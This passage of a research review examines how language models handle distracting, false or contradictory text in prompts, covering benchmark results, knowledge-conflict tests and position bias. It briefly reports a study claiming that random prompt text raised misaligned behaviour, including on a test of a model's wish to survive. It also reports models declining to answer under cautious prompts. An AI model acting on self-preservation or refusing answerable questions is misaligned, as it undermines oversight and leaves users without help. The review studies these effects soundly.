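| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
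| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Every kind of distractor lowered every model's accuracy, and hard negatives lowered accuracy the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest without distractors but came second to gpt-oss-120b with hard negatives.

The averages exaggerate some of the losses because they are harmonic means. For eleven scores $s_1, \dots, s_{11}$, the harmonic mean is

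$$\frac{11}{\sum_i 1/s_i},$$

so one very low score can pull down the whole average. The smallest DeepSeek model's average fell by 81% with hard negatives, largely because its score on the retail task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Its ordinary mean fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fall was 38% by the harmonic mean and 29% by the ordinary one.

The scoring of individual tests also affects how large a drop in quality appears. Many tests count a question as solved if any of eight attempts is correct, so a model that succeeds on 30% of its attempts would score about 94%. This can hide a large drop in the quality of a single answer. The customer-service tasks instead require every attempt to succeed, which magnifies small losses. With four attempts, for example, a fall from 95% to 85% per attempt lowers the score from 81% to 52%.

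Lee and colleagues also claim that random text is enough to make models misaligned. They cite drops on the social-bias test from 94.0% to 60.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0% to 33.7% for DeepSeek-R1, but their table gives these results for hard negatives. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0% and 87.0%. Random chat had a larger effect on a test for a wish to survive, where Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.4% to 53.7%. Some of the damage from random text may come from the length of the prompt, since the researchers drew 100 documents or 20 conversations for each question.

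Giving the models tools such as a document search and a calculator raised scores on clean prompts but lowered them on noisy ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that a distractor can affect an early step, and the result of that step is then added to the prompt for later steps.

### Longer reasoning and a training remedy

When a distractor was more similar to the question, the models reasoned for longer and made more mistakes. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the models seem to reason for longer because they try to use the misleading text. Lee and colleagues conclude that more reasoning makes performance worse in noisy prompts. However, a confusing distractor could separately cause both the longer reasoning and the errors. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same prompts with different limits on reasoning length.

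They then trained three models to cope with distractors. Supervised fine-tuning used examples that contained distractors, while reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers. A version of reinforcement learning called Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) also rewarded the model for quoting or paraphrasing the useful part of the prompt between special tags. Another model judged whether it had done so. The table shows the averages with hard negatives.

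| Model | No extra training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

RARE added about two points to ordinary reinforcement learning in each case. The paper reports a much larger gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents, from 35.7 to 55.5, but the harmonic mean of the eleven scores it lists is only 44.6. The researchers say performance on clean prompts also improved, so some of the gains probably reflect better general problem-solving.

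### When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

Irrelevant text doesn't have to be false. To study a knowledge conflict between the prompt and what a model learned in training, researchers usually build each test item as follows:

1. They ask the model a question without any supporting text.
2. They write a passage that supports a particular wrong answer.
3. They ask the question again with the passage in the prompt and record whether the model keeps its answer, adopts the wrong one or declines to answer.

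Researchers need the first step, asking each question without the passage, to distinguish a model that abandons a correct answer from one that never had it. A model that can't answer a question by itself has little basis for rejecting a false answer in the passage. In *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026), DeepSeek-V3 adopted the false answer for 91.6% of the questions it had failed to answer by itself. Its overall rate of 79.9% implies a rate of about 63% for the questions it had answered correctly.

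In 2024, Su and colleagues built ConflictBank, a large early benchmark, by replacing names and other details in factual claims. Newer benchmarks use more varied and realistic texts. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) paired 81 yes/no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight, with documents that gave opposite answers. The benchmark has 920 items, and the documents average 2,347 words. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models tested.

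| Model | No document | Correct document | Incorrect document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% |

An incorrect document lowered every model's accuracy, but the models were prompted to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge", so a model that gave the document's false answer was following its instructions. The Llama model also did worse with a correct document than with none, so it may have had trouble with the long text itself.

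More recent models also adopt false answers. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The study started with 150 advanced questions about health, psychology and economics and kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model then wrote a credible document supporting a wrong answer.

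In a multiple-choice test, the five models combined chose the document's incorrect answer more often than the correct one in all three subjects. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to the correct answer most often. The models largely resisted the false claims in an older benchmark, which contradict common sense, so tests with obvious falsehoods can make models look more robust than they are.

In the multiple-choice tests, the models mentioned a conflict in only about a third of their responses. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned conflicts more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user. In more realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible, whose errors a user would also find hardest to spot.

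### How much to trust the prompt

A model that always kept its own answer would not be misled by false documents, but it would also reject corrections. This would be a serious fault if, for example, a company had changed its chief executive since the model was trained. How much a model should trust a document depends on how reliable the document and the model's own answer are.

Suppose the document is right with probability $p$ and the model's own answer is right with probability $q$, independently of each other. If exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is the document is

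$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + q(1-p)}.$$

This probability is above one half whenever $p$ is greater than $q$. If a document is 80% reliable and the model's own answer is 90% reliable, the model should give the document only a 31% chance of being right. If the question concerns a recent event and the model's own answer is 5% reliable, that chance is 99%. The model should therefore trust the same source more on some questions than on others.

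Lai and Huang measured both kinds of mistake by giving models a true or a false passage with each question. They used 1,827 questions about events from before the models' training ended and 1,802 about later events. The Baseline prompt asked the model to use both sources and give the answer it believed correct. The Verify prompt asked it to check whether the passage was trustworthy, but also to base its answer mainly on the passage. The table shows results for the earlier events.

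| Model | False answer adopted, Baseline | False answer adopted, Verify | Correct with true passage, Baseline | Correct with true passage, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |

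Verify made every model worse in both respects. With false passages, the models often gave up answers they had got right under Baseline. With true passages, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini lost accuracy mostly because they declined to answer.

The instruction to rely on the passage seems to have caused the rise in false answers. On 902 of the later questions, a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check raised the rate at which o4-mini adopted false answers from 82.3% to 97.3%. Adding the check lowered the rate slightly, to 95.6%. The prompts also differed in their wording, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the effects of the two instructions.

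A third prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge. On earlier events, this restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had abandoned under Verify, and all five models' accuracy with true passages differed from Baseline by less than one point. The warning helped much less on later events, where o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers. Without passages, the models had answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of these questions correctly, so they had little knowledge of their own to use.

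When a model doesn't know the answer itself, making it more cautious can lead it to answer less often without making it more accurate. Verify lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's adoption of false answers on later events from 71.6% to 60.9%, but its accuracy with true passages also fell, from 71.6% to 56.0%. Of the 247 responses that no longer gave the false answer, only four were correct; in the other 243, the model declined to answer.

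Training can sometimes improve both the use of correct documents and resistance to incorrect ones. In *HealthContradict*, Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on biomedical text, was more accurate than the original by 21 points with correct documents and 23 points with incorrect ones. A similar fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B gained 11 points with correct documents but lost 13 with incorrect ones, apparently because it had only become more likely to follow the text.

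A model can also report the disagreement instead of silently choosing one version. In the writing tasks, Luo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 usually did what the user asked and corrected the false claim more often than the other models, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. Contrary to their expectations, no model became consistently more cautious across subjects, document formats and levels of risk when an error could do more harm. The models also occasionally reported a conflict when the document was correct.

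### When documents contradict each other

A prompt can also contain several documents that disagree. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, collected 5,781 examples in a dataset called ContextConflict. They divided the conflicts into six types and tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Three types have a correct answer. For the others, a good summary should cover all the passages, so the researchers measured how evenly the model had used them. They calculated how much each passage increased the probability that a separate language model assigned to the summary, averaged over different combinations of the other passages. The imbalance score is 0 if all passages contributed equally and 100 if only one contributed.

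| Type | How the passages disagree | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Facts changed over time | 68.0% accuracy |
| Misinformation | Some passages are false | 61.5% accuracy |
| Inferential | Lines of reasoning lead to different conclusions | 44.3% accuracy |
| Granularity | One answer is more specific than another | Imbalance of 20.2 |
| Ambiguity | One name refers to different people or things | Imbalance of 20.5 |
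| Perspective | Sources hold opposing views | Imbalance of 29.8 |

Models need different abilities to resolve these different conflicts. Dates can settle a temporal conflict, but two equally credible claims about a drug may contain no clue about which is false. In one misinformation example, a true statement about lung disease appears with two false ones, so a model that followed the majority would be wrong. To answer correctly, it would have to rely on its own medical knowledge, which again raises the question of how far to trust the prompt.

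Measurements of models' internal activity suggest that they can often detect conflicts that they fail to resolve. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The classifiers could distinguish conflicting passages from consistent ones for most types of conflict. They were much less successful with news articles that expressed different political views by selecting different facts, without directly contradicting each other.

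*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reports acknowledge disagreements. The method splits a report into claims and checks each one against every source. A claim counts as conflicting if at least one source supports it and another contradicts it. A suitably qualified claim can avoid being counted as conflicting, because a source that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it.

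GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B each wrote 100 reports on controversial subjects. Between 51% and 54% of the claims were conflicting. Detailed instructions to hedge and mention disagreements hardly changed this share, which was then between 50% and 56%.

These figures probably overstate the problem. A sentence such as "Study A found a benefit, but study B found none" acknowledges the disagreement, but the method may split it into two claims and count each as conflicting. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be why the more detailed instructions didn't help. Scoring whole sentences as well as individual claims would show whether the reports were one-sided.

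Telling a model about the conflicts can help. Liu and colleagues had models answer questions about common misconceptions using search results, then showed them the conflicts the method had found and asked them to answer again. On the questions with conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 correct answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy over the whole test rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% for a prompt that only asked it to consider the evidence carefully.

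### First or last

The order of conflicting documents can affect a model's answer, but findings differ on which position models favour. Yang and colleagues found that all seven models they tested drew most heavily on the first passage. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct summarised ambiguous names from an average of about three passages, the first accounted for 69% of the measured influence. ConflictBank, by contrast, had found that larger models favoured later evidence.

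*HealthContradict* allows a direct test, because it presents the same two documents in both orders.

| Model | Correct document first | Correct document last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | 70.2% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Meditron3-8B | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| BioMed-Llama-3.2-1B | 51.4% | 57.3% |

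Four of these models did better when the correct document came first, two did better when it came last, and one showed almost no difference. GPT-4o had the strongest bias towards the first document, which doesn't fit a general rule that larger models favour later evidence. But its score rose from 64.5% with the incorrect document alone to 81.1% when the correct one followed it, so it still made considerable use of the second document.

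The studies also used documents of different lengths and measured different things. A model may draw most of a summary from the first passage but still choose the last passage's answer when asked for a single answer. To find out whether models consistently favor earlier or later passages, researchers would have to give the same models the same passages in every order and ask for both a summary and a single answer.

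Yang and colleagues report that the first passage still dominated after they shuffled the order, but they don't make clear whether "first" refers to the new order or the original one. If it refers to the new order, the result would support an effect of position. If it refers to the original order, the result would mean that something about the passage's content gave it more influence.

They also tried to correct the imbalance by shifting the model's internal activity towards its average response to the individual passages. This raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on temporal conflicts from 19.5% to 38.7%. However, an existing method that only makes the model rely more on the prompt raised it to 34.7%. Most of the gain could therefore have come from relying more on the passages in general, rather than from treating them more equally.

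### Typing errors and formatting

Smaller faults in a prompt, such as typos, can also change a model's answer. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, from 2025, simulated typing mistakes using the keyboard layouts of different languages. The mistakes generally hurt performance more on tasks that required reasoning or writing than on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models also tended to perform better despite typos in languages with plentiful training data, probably because they had more ways to work out the intended word from its context.

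A prompt's formatting can affect a model's accuracy even if every word is correct. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points by varying details such as spacing, capitalisation and the punctuation between a question and its answer. In 2025, *Flaw or Artifact?* argued that much of the sensitivity reported in such studies came from rigid scoring methods, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of its form. When another language model judged whether the answers were correct, results varied much less between prompt templates.

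Robustness to wording means giving the same answer to prompts that ask for the same thing. A model should still respond to changes in meaning. The instructions in *FutureBench* assigned different levels of authority to the passage, so a model should respond to them to some extent.

### What tests of finished models can't show

These benchmarks show how particular models behave, but rarely why. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 differ in their training text, fine-tuning, rewards and probably their architecture. If one flags more conflicts than the other, any of these differences could be the cause. A model's preference for the first document could come from the way attention works or from training texts that put important information first.

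Comparisons between model sizes are also confounded, because developers often change the data and training methods along with the number of weights. The tests don't measure the strength of a model's inductive bias either. A model might reject a false document because its training strongly favored the correct answer, because the document looks unreliable, or because fine-tuning made it less likely to rely on any supplied text. Models that reject the document for different reasons would respond differently to a true correction.

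Comparing a model before and after a known change in training gives better evidence. The Meditron models share their starting points with ordinary Llama and Qwen models, so any differences between them must come from the additional training. But that training changed both what the Meditron models know about medicine and how they use documents. To separate these effects, developers could train copies of one model on the same facts and vary only how often following a supplied document leads to the right answer. They could then test each copy with false documents and true corrections.
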